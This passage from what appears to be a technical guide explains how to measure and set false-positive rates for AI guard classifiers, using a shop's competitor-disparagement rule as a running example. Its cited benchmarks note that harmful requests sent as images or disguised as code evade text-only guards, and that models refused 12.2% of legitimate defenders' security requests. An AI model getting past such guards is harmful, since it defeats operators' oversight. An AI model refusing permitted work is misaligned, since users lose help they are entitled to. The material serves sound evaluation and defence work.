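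The shop also has to know its base rate, which it can estimate from unlabelled traffic using a method from Saerens and colleagues. The method corrects every score using a guessed base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In their simulation with a network trained on balanced data, it estimated 14.7% when the true rate was 10%, and 21.4% when it was 20%. They didn't test anything near 0.1%, where a small error in the scores could shift the estimate by more than the true rate itself.

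Labelling a random sample isn't much better. If the managers read 1,000 replies and find one violation, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate is about 0.003% to 0.56%. Across that range, the probability that a reply scoring 0.99 is a violation goes from 0.3% to 36%, so the shop can't tell whether it exceeds the 10% threshold.

### Setting the threshold from compliant cases alone

An operator can avoid the base rate by fixing the FPR instead. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, do this for email filters with a standard technique called split conformal prediction. For the shop, it works like this:

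1. Train the guard, then stop changing it.
2. Collect *n* compliant cases that had no part in training. This is the calibration set. Score each one.
3. For a new case, count how many calibration cases score at least as high, add 1, and divide by *n* + 1. The result is the case's p-value.
4. Block the case if its p-value is no higher than the target FPR.

If the new case is compliant and comes from the same source as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. With 99 calibration cases, its p-value is as low as 1/100 only if it scores highest, which has a 1 in 100 chance. The FPR is therefore at most 1%, and tied scores only lower it. With 98 cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/99, which is above 1%, so the guard would never block anything. A 1% target needs at least 99 compliant cases, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

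The guarantee doesn't depend on how good or well calibrated the scores are, so even a useless guard would meet the target, though it would miss nearly every violation. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) explains that overconfident scores push the threshold to a more extreme value, which makes it more sensitive to chance in a small calibration set.

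The guaranteed 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn, but the shop draws only one. With 99 cases, its threshold has a 37% chance (0.99^99) of a true FPR above 1%, and about a 5% chance of one above 3%.

Neyman-Pearson classification gives a stronger promise: the FPR is below the limit with a chosen confidence. *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2018) presents an algorithm for this that is meant to work with many types of classifier. The threshold is again one of the calibration scores, but it is higher than the score that 99% of the calibration cases fall below, which *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) calls the classical choice. If the threshold is the highest of *n* compliant scores, the FPR exceeds a limit α with probability (1 − α)^*n*. This probability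 must be no higher than the permitted risk, a condition that *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) also states for its own method.

The table gives the threshold for a 1% target under both methods. The guard blocks anything that scores above it.

| Compliant cases | Split conformal | Chance that its FPR is above 1% | Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 37% | Not possible |
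| 299 | 3rd highest | 42% | Highest score |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 46% | 5th highest |

More calibration cases reduce the size of the conformal threshold's overshoot but not its likelihood. When Bista and colleagues drew calibration sets of different sizes for one classifier, the FPR averaged 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 points with 100 cases to 0.2 points with 1,000. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 compliant cases and having people review everything until the operator has that many.

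### Scores that come in steps

Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with thresholds tuned on a validation set, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate with both. They tested three models on separating legitimate emails from phishing and spam, using 7,991 test emails. They fine-tuned BERT for the task and only prompted the other two for a probability.

| | Distinct scores | Tuned threshold: FPR | Recall | Conformal threshold: FPR | Recall |
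|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

Claude answered with round numbers such as 0.7 or 0.95, and a threshold must block either all the emails with the same score or none of them. For GPT-4o, the only available false-positive rates near the target were 1.5% and 0.1%. Averaging three varied answers gave more thresholds to choose from and recovered some recall, at three times the cost.

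Claude's false-positive rate of 4% under the tuned threshold is too far above the target to be due to chance, given 1,705 legitimate validation emails. The threshold probably fell on a score that many legitimate emails shared, and the rule blocked all of them. If so, much of the conformal method's advantage here came from handling ties correctly, and counting the blocked validation emails would also have revealed the problem.

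An operator that prompts a model for a "probability of violation" will also get scores that move in steps. For finer scores, it can use the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", if the provider exposes it, or a trained classifier, whose scores are nearly continuous.

### When the calibration cases don't match the traffic

Both methods assume that calibration cases and new compliant cases are exchangeable, meaning that a new case is no more likely to rank high or low than any other. The shop would break this assumption if it calibrated on chats its staff wrote and then ran the guard on an agent's replies. A Christmas rush or a new product line could also break it.

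Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT to a 1% false-positive rate on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron. When they tested it on legitimate emails from a different collection, SpamAssassin, the rate was 2.1%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% whether it was calibrated on Enron and tested on SpamAssassin or the other way round.

Moving a threshold to a different source of text can also make a detector miss attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set the thresholds of prompt-injection detectors at a 1% FPR on one source of harmless text and applied them to others. Prompt-Guard-2 missed between 22% and 100% of one kind of attack, depending on which source the threshold came from. With a threshold set on the target's own harmless documents, it missed 68%. The threshold that gave the 22% miss rate was looser than this one, so it almost certainly flagged more than 1% of the target's harmless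 documents.

How the shop confirms that a case is compliant can introduce the same problem. If the calibration set contains only replies that an earlier filter passed, it lacks the compliant replies that look most like violations. The threshold then comes out too low, and the guard blocks those replies. A random sample of recent traffic avoids this. It may contain an unnoticed violation or two, but these can only raise the threshold, which lowers recall without adding false positives.

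Bista and colleagues recalibrate with fresh compliant cases after any change to the model or the prompt. Retraining the same guard with a different random seed also counts as a change because it shifts all the scores.

### How many cases a claim needs

Testing the guard on separate cases lets the managers count false positives directly, and the arithmetic is the same as for the Neyman-Pearson threshold. Suppose the guard flags none of 299 independent compliant cases. If its FPR were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the FPR is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 compliant cases with no false positives. After *n* compliant cases with no false positives, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is approximately 3/*n*.

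A single false positive raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473 for the 1% claim, and from 2,995 to about 4,740 for the 0.1% claim. A guard with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit the shop wants to prove, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a false positive. To have an 80% chance of proving that this guard's FPR is below 0.1%, the shop needs more than 19,000 compliant cases and has to allow up to 12 false positives.

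The same reasoning applies to recall. If the guard catches 20 of 20 violations, its recall is above about 86% with 95% confidence, because a guard with 86% recall would catch all 20 about one time in 20. Catching 19 of 20 shows only that recall is above about 78%. The smallest test that can show recall above 95% has 59 violations, and the guard has to catch all of them.

In *BACGUARD*, Ndebugre (2026) tests a guard that stands between users and a web application and blocks requests for data that belongs to someone else, mostly by looking up the owner in the application's database. On simulated traffic for three applications, it blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, and he reports a 95% upper bound of 0.22% on the FPR. He names Wilson's method for his confidence intervals. With no false positives, its upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96, which gives 3.84/1,735.84, or 0.22%.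 A one-sided bound like those above would be 0.17%.

Scripts generated the traffic behind this figure, and Ndebugre writes that a fuller evaluation needs real production traffic, particularly for rare legitimate requests. Another of his results has a more serious problem. A guard blocked none of 810 legitimate requests on a practice application, which gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the false-positive rate, but the 810 were 27 different requests, each repeated 30 times. As he says, the interval shows how consistent the guard is from run to run, not how it would treat new requests. With 27 cases instead of 810, the same formula gives an upper limit of 12.5%.

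### Calls from the same session

An agent's tool calls have a milder version of this problem. Calls in one session share a customer, an order and often the same phrases. If the guard wrongly flags "Yes, the lid fits" once, it will probably flag it again when the customer asks about a second jar. The shop therefore learns less about the false-positive rate from 50 calls in one session than from 50 calls from different customers.

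Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the shop tests 3,000 calls from 60 sessions of 50 calls each, and the correlation between false positives in a session is 0.2. The divisor is 10.8, so the 3,000 calls are equivalent to about 278 independent ones, which isn't enough even for the 1% claim. If the guard flags nothing, the shop can't estimate the correlation, so it is safer to count sessions instead of calls. Sixty sessions without a false positive show that the guard interrupts fewer than about 5% of compliant sessions.

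Taking one random call from each session makes the calls close to independent. Another option is to treat the session as the unit throughout. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which concerns robots, calibrates on the monitor's highest score in each successful episode. The conformal guarantee then covers whole episodes, so at most 1% of successful episodes set off an alarm, however many steps they have.

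Calibrating on maximum scores can also greatly reduce the calibration data needed. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into overlapping windows and flags the document if any window scores too high. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a 1% FPR per window would flag 98% of harmless documents if the windows were independent. Flagging only 1% of them would require an FPR of about 0.0025% per window, and a conformal threshold for that target needs about 40,000 harmless windows. Calibrating on each document's maximum score instead takes only 99 harmless documents. The shop can do the same with 99 compliant sessions, although the high maximum scores of long sessions will raise the threshold and make the guard miss more violations.

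The same choice of unit applies when reporting uncertainty. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, reports the share of tasks with at least one flagged output and calculates the intervals for its task-level rates by resampling whole tasks.

### Reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Vendors and researchers often report accuracy or F1 on a test set with about equal numbers of violating and compliant cases. As the *BARRED* results showed, accuracy on such a set doesn't reveal the FPR. A guard with 95% recall and a 5% FPR has the same 95% accuracy as one with 91% recall and a 1% FPR.

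*PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a prompt-injection detector with an F1 above 0.98 on data like its training set. At its chosen threshold, 89% of its flags would be correct if one case in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were. These figures imply a false-positive rate (FPR) of a little over 1%, which has little effect on an F1 score. F1 at a fixed threshold also depends on both how well the guard ranks cases and where the threshold is set. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports that its detector's FPR at a threshold of 0.5 rose with document length, although the ranking stayed good.

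AUROC measures only the ranking, and it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no shop would use. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) instead reports recall at fixed false-positive rates, on about 24,000 test cases. The PromptGuard and InjecGuard rows show earlier detectors. The other rows show PromptShield's own detector, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA on training sets of different sizes.

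| | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield, 1,000 examples | 0.981 | 62.0% | 28.1% |
| PromptShield, 5,000 examples | 0.991 | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| PromptShield, 20,000 examples | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

PromptGuard has a much better AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a 1% FPR and more at 0.1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found that the models with the best rankings were not always the best at low FPRs. In the training-set rows, going from 1,000 to 20,000 examples raised the AUROC by only 0.017 but more than doubled recall at a 0.1% FPR. A guard trained on 1,000 examples may therefore seem good enough judging by its AUROC and still miss seven in ten violations at the FPR the shop needs.

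PromptGuard also did badly at its default threshold of 0.5, flagging 2.9% of harmless texts and catching 22.8% of attacks. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false-positive rate down to 1%. Meta, which makes PromptGuard, had reported that it caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate in Meta's own tests.

These recall figures are somewhat inflated because Jacob and colleagues picked each threshold using the same cases they then tested on. They write that they should have used the validation set and advise others to do so. *Passing the Test You Trained On* makes the same choice and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. The estimates at the lowest FPRs are also fragile. Even if all 24,000 test cases had been harmless, an FPR of 0.05% would mean only 12 false positives, so a few odd texts could shift both the threshold and the recall.

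A useful report for the shop would include the counts and the source of the threshold. For example, it could read, "We set the threshold on 2,000 random compliant replies from August. In September the guard flagged 3 of 5,000 compliant replies, each from a different session, and 41 of 50 violating ones." A reader can calculate from these counts that the FPR is below 0.16% and recall is above about 71%, each with 95% confidence.

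### More labels to test than to train

The classifiers in the earlier sections learned from 80 to a few thousand labels. Supporting the 0.1% claim requires at least 2,995 compliant cases, in addition to about 1,000 for calibration. At one label a minute, labelling the 2,995 cases would take a manager 50 hours, three times as long as labelling 1,000 training examples.

On ordinary traffic, the managers can skip most of that reading, because a reply the guard didn't flag can't be a false positive, whatever its correct label. The shop can run the guard over 3,000 random replies, have the managers read only the flagged ones, and treat the rest as compliant. At the shop's base rate of violations, this mislabels about three replies. For calibration, the managers can similarly read only the highest-scoring replies, since only those affect the threshold.

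The saving doesn't apply to measuring recall (the share of violations the guard catches) or the FPR on rare kinds of compliant reply. Collecting 59 violations from random traffic would take about 59,000 replies, and somebody would have to read the unflagged ones to find the violations the guard missed. If 1 in 100 replies passes on a recall notice, the shop needs about 29,900 replies to find the 299 that could show an FPR below 1% on recall notices. The managers can write such replies or have a model generate them, but they then have to check every label, and the result covers only the replies they thought of. For these cases, showing that the guard rarely blocks legitimate work can easily take more labels than training it did.

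## Testing whether the guard blocks more than the policy forbids

Suppose 1 in 2,000 of the shop's compliant replies tells a customer whether a lid or a charger fits a competitor's product, and the guard flags all of these but no other compliant replies. Its false-positive rate (FPR) on ordinary traffic is then 0.05%, half of what the shop allows. If passing a test on 2,995 random compliant replies requires zero false positives, the guard has a 22% chance of passing. At 100,000 replies a day, it would block about 50 answers a day that clause 4 allows.

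The FPR on random compliant traffic shows how often the guard blocks a typical allowed reply. It can easily be low even when the guard enforces a broader rule than the policy, because the compliant replies that the broader rule would block may be rare. To find this overreach, the shop has to collect hard negatives and measure the FPR on those alone.

The same guard can block difficult benign prompts far more often than ordinary ones. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran two general safety classifiers on 100 benign prompts chosen to be difficult and 100 ordinary ones. Their published differences imply that WildGuard blocked 78 of the difficult prompts and 13 of the ordinary ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 10 and 1. WildGuard over-blocked more but also had better recall, blocking all 100 plainly harmful requests compared with 81 for Llama Guard 3.

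### Public tests made of harmless look-alikes

XSTest measures whether a model wrongly classifies harmless prompts as harmful when they contain language associated with harm. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", where "bomb" means "fail". The difficult prompts in the comparison above come from OR-Bench, a similar collection. Its hard set contains benign requests selected because models are likely to refuse them wrongly.

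The largest recent comparison on these sets is *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), which tests the security company HiveTrace's own guard and 34 others on 44 datasets. The median guard wrongly flagged 10.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 58.3% of OR-Bench's hard set.

The table gives their overall scores for seven guards, including the six that ranked highest across all the datasets. Each score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless prompts the guard passed and the share of harmful prompts it caught, so 1 is perfect and a low share of either lowers the score. The OR-Bench score combines two sets.

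| | Parameters | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| OpenGuardrails | 15 billion | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| SingGuard | 2 billion | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The first six guards are within 0.04 of each other on XSTest but range from 0.34 to 0.87 on OR-Bench. Both sets consist of harmless prompts that look harmful, but an operator who tested only on XSTest would have thought that Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard over-block about equally.

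Two other tests cover prompt injection. NotInject consists of benign inputs that contain words common in injection attacks, such as "ignore". A prompt in that style might be "Can I ignore the warning light on my kettle?" According to *PIDS-Bench*, NotInject's developers traced guards' errors on it to shortcut learning, where a guard relies on words that happen to go with the label. They also cautioned that the test may underestimate over-blocking on realistic prompts from varied fields.

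CAPTURE, by Kholkar and Ahuja, is closer to what a single operator needs. It uses a few examples from the application's own field to build a test for both missed attacks and false alarms, and the guards it tested had high rates of both. The shop could do something similar by giving a model a few of its own conversations and asking for harmless replies that sound like disparagement.

In both NotInject and CAPTURE, however, a model wrote the benign prompts and included the trigger words. Prompts written this way contain only trigger words that the model generates or its user supplies, and customers may use others.

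### PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench*, published in September 2026, compares benign prompts written as a test with benign prompts written for other reasons. Its set of hard negatives has 1,472 benign prompts, of which 600 were written for the benchmark to resemble attacks, in eight groups such as security lessons, guardrail design and role-play. The other 872 come from three public collections of conversations and instructions. A topic filter selected them for subjects such as security and system prompts, whether or not any detector had flagged them.

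A reviewer checked 200 of the 1,472 prompts and found three that were not clearly benign. A second reviewer, who could not see the first one's labels, disagreed about one prompt. Label errors can therefore explain at most a few percentage points of the rates below.

The developers trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts: a logistic regression on words and word pairs, and two neural language models, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa. They trained each neural model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They also tested four detectors that anyone can download. All figures are for the detectors' default settings, which for most is a threshold of 0.5.

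| | F1 on the ordinary test | Outside prompts flagged (872) | Written prompts flagged (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

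DeBERTa looks excellent on the ordinary test, where it also flagged only 1.2% of the benign prompts, but it flagged nearly a third of the outside prompts. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 had lower rates than most, but they caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test. ProtectAI's detector flagged the written prompts five times as often as the outside ones, while the logistic regression flagged them less often, so the written prompts were not always harder.

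The developers then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 for the three detectors they had trained, looking for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or above and flagged no more than 10% of the outside prompts. No threshold did both for any detector or seed. With F1 held at 0.95, the lowest average false positive rate on the outside prompts was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the logistic regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT. ProtectAI's detector had a rate below 10% at its default threshold, but its F1 was only 0.90.

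Raising the threshold didn't help because the wrongly flagged benign prompts scored the same as real attacks. In one DeBERTa run, 32.1% of all the benign prompts used as hard negatives scored 0.9 or more and 62.8% scored 0.1 or less, so only about 5% lay in between.

The best threshold also varied widely between training runs. For each of five DeBERTa runs with the same data and settings, the developers picked the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set. The chosen thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. F1 barely changed over most of that range, so small random differences in training determined which threshold scored highest. Error rates were similar across runs, but there is no particular reason to reuse one run's threshold for another.

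The developers also tested the usual remedy, training on hard negatives. They added 419 benign prompts with security language and retrained both neural detectors.

| | Written prompts flagged | Outside prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, before | 48.1% | 31.4% |
| DeBERTa, after | 0.1% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, before | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| DistilBERT, after | 1.2% | 39.0% |

The remedy nearly eliminated over-blocking on the prompts the team wrote, but it did not reduce DeBERTa's over-blocking on outside prompts. DistilBERT's improvement on the outside prompts could be chance, since it varied a lot between the five runs. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. The detectors most likely learned to recognise the team's style of writing hard negatives. If the shop's managers tested a guard on cases from the same source as its training data, they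 could see the FPR drop from 48% to almost zero while the guard wrongly blocked customers as often as before.

The developers did not test hard negatives drawn from the same kind of source as the outside prompts, but one of their breakdowns suggests that this might help. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations that contributed nothing to the training data. It flagged 18.3% and 4.7% of the prompts from the other two collections, and the training data included paraphrases of different prompts from those two. The collections also differ in other ways. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the outside prompts with explicit instructions such as "act as" or "imagine you are" and 24.7% of the others, but the developers still found a smaller effect of the source after allowing for this.

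Changing the format made over-blocking worse. The developers embedded 333 of the hard negatives in structured data, padded them with other text, or added a prefix that resembled a system instruction. DeBERTa flagged 72%, 80% and 92% of these versions, respectively. A guard that reads tool results or forwarded emails will constantly receive text in formats like these.

The developers emphasize that these stress rates measure sensitivity to a particular kind of text and don't predict the FPR in deployment. The deployment FPR also depends on how common that text is. If 1 in 100 of an operator's benign messages resembled the outside prompts, DeBERTa's 31.4% rate would add about 0.3 percentage points to the everyday FPR. For a software company whose customers ask about prompts and security in a third of their messages, it would add about 10 points.

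### Gains against disguised text that cost legitimate messages

HiveTraceGuard-Pro is a guard for Russian and English with 0.6 billion parameters. Oblakov and colleagues trained it on 464,092 examples, pairing harmful ones with benign ones on the same subject where they could. It ranked third of the 35 guards overall. Across all datasets combined, it missed fewer harmful cases than the median guard (15.6% compared with 22.2%) but wrongly flagged more benign ones (26.8% compared with 22.7%).

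Attackers often disguise a request by changing how it is written, so the team trained the guard on disguised versions of both harmful and benign examples. The finished guard wrongly flagged 5.3% of 450 plain benign requests, 17.3% of the same requests in capitals, and 26.2% when they were typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language. Across six rounds of adding data and one change to the training objective, versions of the guard that caught more disguised harmful text also tended to flag more disguised benign text. All the versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether a larger model would avoid this trade-off.

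This result comes from the team's own guard, and the 35-guard comparison did not test whether other guards have the same problem. It is still relevant to any operator whose customers type in capitals when angry.

The team used most of its test sets to decide which changes to keep, but it reserved one until the guard was final and ran it once. The guard had flagged 4.3% and 19.3% of the safe replies in two of the earlier sets. In the reserved set it flagged 40 of 71, or 56%. With so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 67%, but even 45% is more than twice the higher of the earlier rates. The safe replies in the reserved set answered jailbreak attempts, and many continued a role-play in character without harmful content. The team describes this as a narrow style that the guard may not have been prepared for. A shop's guard could also be unprepared for an ordinary style that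 nobody thought to include.

A single rate would also have hidden how much the guard's over-blocking varied by subject. The team tested it in Russian on benign and harmful replies about the same subjects, with 110 benign replies per subject. The guard flagged 37% of the benign replies about cybercrime and 29% of those about weapons, but none about religion, discrimination or violence. Its F1 on cybercrime was still 0.84 because it caught every harmful reply.

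### Separating the guard's blocks from the agent's refusals

A customer who asks whether a lid fits a Brand X jar and gets no answer can't tell whether the guard blocked the reply or the agent declined to give one. The shop needs to know which happened, because retraining the guard won't help if the agent is the cause. The August 2026 study by Zhang, Guan and colleagues shows how to separate the two. When a guard blocks something, the system replaces the agent's reply with a fixed message. The evaluator can count the guard's blocks by searching for that exact message, then have a model or a person judge which of the remaining replies are refusals.

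The evaluators applied this to WildGuard in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each test. When the attacker disguised the requests, for instance as code to complete, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41–45% of the refusals. Its share rose to 99% when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guard would see. When the harmful request was sent as a picture of text, its share was 0% because WildGuard can't read images.

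In a related test with pictures, the two text-only guards blocked none of the harmful requests and none of the benign ones, ordinary or difficult. An operator that tested such a guard only on benign pictures would record a false positive rate of zero. Every test for over-blocking therefore needs some violating cases, to confirm that the guard receives the text and can flag it.

The study also ran the models without a guard, because the guard's share of refusals doesn't measure what adding the guard changed. The shop can do the same with harmless questions. Suppose its agent declines 12 of 100 questions about competitors when no guard is running. With the guard on, the guard blocks 20 replies and the agent declines 9 of the other questions. The guard accounts for 20 of the 29 unanswered questions, or 69%. But 3 of the replies it blocked were already refusals, such as "I can't agree that Brand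 X jars are junk", so adding the guard removed 17 answers.

The agent's share of refusals can be substantial. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes how the AI company Scale analysed 2,390 requests to language models from students defending live computer systems in a US competition. All were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. A refusal was 2.72 times as likely when the request contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell".

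These refusals came from the models themselves and no guard was tested, so the 12.2% doesn't measure how often a guard would block such requests. The 2.72 also doesn't isolate the effect of the words. A student who analyses malware can hardly avoid "payload", and the task may contribute to refusals as much as the word does. The task less easily explains why the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when Scale's team removed statements such as "I'm on the blue team" from requests. An operator that adds "you are allowed to compare products" to its agent's instructions should check that the agent does compare them more often.

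### A test plan for the competitor rule

For each clause of its policy, the shop can start by writing compliant replies that a guard would flag only if it were enforcing a broader rule.

| Clause | A compliant reply | The broader rule that a flag would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the agent's words count | "Your refund is on its way." (after the customer's long rant about Brand X) | No criticism by anyone in the conversation |
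| 2. Who is a competitor | "I'm sorry, the courier lost your parcel." | No criticism of any company |
| 2. Who is a competitor | "The Brand Y kettle we sell gets hot at the handle." (Brand Y supplies the shop) | No criticism of any brand |
| 3. Unfavourable statements | "Brand X makes a good jar too." | No mention of competitors |
| 4. Facts on the sheet | "Theirs holds one litre and ours holds two." | No comparisons |
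| 4. Recall notices on file | "Brand X has recalled the large jar because it can shatter." | No bad news about a competitor |
| 4. Sympathy | "That's a shame about your Brand X jar." | No mention of a competitor's faults |
| 5. Which facts count | "Their warranty is six months." (the sheet lists six months, but Brand X has since extended it) | The guard's own knowledge overrides the sheet |
| 6. Several statements | "I'm sorry yours broke. They have recalled that jar." (notice on file) | One excuse per reply |

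Each compliant reply should be paired with a closely matched reply that violates the clause, as in the shop's labelled pairs. If the guard allows both, it isn't applying the clause.

Sixty compliant replies per row, with none flagged, would show that the guard's FPR on that row is below 5%. For the nine rows that is 540 replies, or about 27 hours of work at three minutes to write and check each one, plus the time for the violating twins. The shop can write fewer replies for the rows that matter least to customers. It should also report each row separately, because an overall FPR can hide a failure on one exception. For example, a guard that flags 30 of 60 recall notices and no other compliant replies has an overall FPR of 5.6%, which looks like a general weakness even though all the errors are on recall notices.

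Neither the people who built the training set nor the model that generated its data should write these replies. *PIDS-Bench* shows how misleading the test can be otherwise. The shop could ask three support workers who have never seen the training examples. They get the clauses and a few real customer questions, and write the answers they would want to give. The managers then label the replies without seeing the guard's verdicts. As Oblakov and colleagues did, the shop should keep part of the set unused until the guard is final.

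The shop also needs replies from real conversations, because even independent writers know that they are writing a test. It can copy the topic filter that *PIDS-Bench* used by searching old chats for competitors' names and words such as "recall", "broke" and "cheaper", then taking 200 compliant replies at random from the matches. A second random sample from the rest of the traffic covers conversations that the word list misses. Both samples should include any replies that a running guard has blocked.

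The two samples can be combined into an everyday rate. If *q* is the share of compliant replies that match the search, *h* the guard's FPR on those and *o* its FPR on the rest, then

FPR = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*o*.

Suppose 1 in 100 compliant replies concerns competitors, and the guard flags 3% of those and 0.05% of the rest. The everyday FPR is then 0.08%, within the shop's 0.1% target. Out of about 100,000 compliant replies a day, the guard would block 30 of the 1,000 that concern competitors and about 50 of the other 99,000. The managers decide whether blocking 30 out of 1,000 is acceptable, and they need to see the two rates separately to do so.

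Over-blocking can also affect some customers more than others. A trade buyer who compares suppliers might ask about competitors in one message out of five. At the same 3% rate, the guard would wrongly block 0.6% of the replies to that buyer because of competitor questions alone, 20 times the rate for a customer who asks once in a hundred messages. A test of the guard alone would not show this difference, because the guard treats both customers' questions identically. The shop has to weight the results by what each group of customers asks.

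The FPR also varies with the kind of text. In *PIDS-Bench*, the logistic regression wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, 1.2% of financial ones, 0.4% of computer code and no medical ones, so the average of about 7% is not close to any of the four rates. In the 35-guard comparison, HiveTraceGuard-Pro did well on the team's own Russian requests, but its FPR on one set of English requests was 36.7%, compared with 8.9% for the median guard.

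To test whether the guard treats languages differently, the shop can have a fluent speaker translate the nine rows of test replies and compare the guard's verdicts on each pair. If the guard passes "That's a shame about your Brand X jar" in English but flags it in Spanish, only the language has changed. The same method works for customer messages in capitals or with spelling mistakes. The shop can also split the replayed traffic by categories it already records, such as channel (chat or email) and account type (trade or private). Twenty replies from a group are too few to support a claim about it.

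Finally, someone should read the wrongly flagged replies and sort them by cause. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillGate* for a scanner that checks instruction files for coding agents before installation. It wrongly flagged about 17 of 1,500 harmless files, compared with 261 and 756 for two existing tools. The most common cause was documentation containing encoded text, which set off a rule meant to catch hidden attack code. The shop might find a similarly narrow cause. For example, if 25 of the 30 wrongly flagged recall notices include the word "shatter", the guard has probably learned to treat that word as an insult.

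## What happens after a flag, and how the guard is corrected in use

Sorting the wrongly flagged replies by cause helps the shop fix some of these errors, but its guard will still flag some legitimate work. The harm depends on what the shop's software does with a flag, which the shop can change without new labels or training.

### Five responses to a flag

The table reuses the earlier example of a guard that checks 100,000 cases a day and flags 95 violating and 999 compliant ones. Here, every case is a reply to a customer.

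| Response | What a wrongly flagged customer gets | What the 999 false positives cost each day | What happens to the 95 violating replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | A fixed message instead of an answer | 999 unanswered customers | No customer reads them |
| Ask a person | The answer, late | 33 hours of staff time, at two minutes each | The reviewer stops them, if still paying attention |
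| Send it to a stronger checker | The answer after a few seconds, unless the checker errs too | About two hours of processing, at 8 seconds each | The checker stops most of them |
| Hand the question to another model | An answer, perhaps a worse one | 999 possibly weaker answers | The customer gets the other model's reply instead |
| Log only | The answer at once | Nothing, apart from the time to read the log | All 95 reach customers |

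At the earlier costs of $4 for a wrong block and $36 for a disparaging reply, the 999 wrong blocks cost the shop $3,996 a day and the 95 correct ones save it $3,420, so the shop would be better off without the guard at this threshold.

A cheaper response also justifies a lower threshold than the 10% those costs give for blocking. If sending a reply to a stronger checker costs 5 cents in compute and waiting time, and the checker is reliable, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.05/36.05, or about 0.14%. The guard can then flag many more replies, because most of the customers affected will notice only a short delay.

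Asking a person works better for refunds than for chat. If the agent proposes 300 refunds a day and the guard flags 5% of them, a supervisor has 15 to review, compared with 1,094 flagged replies in the chat example.

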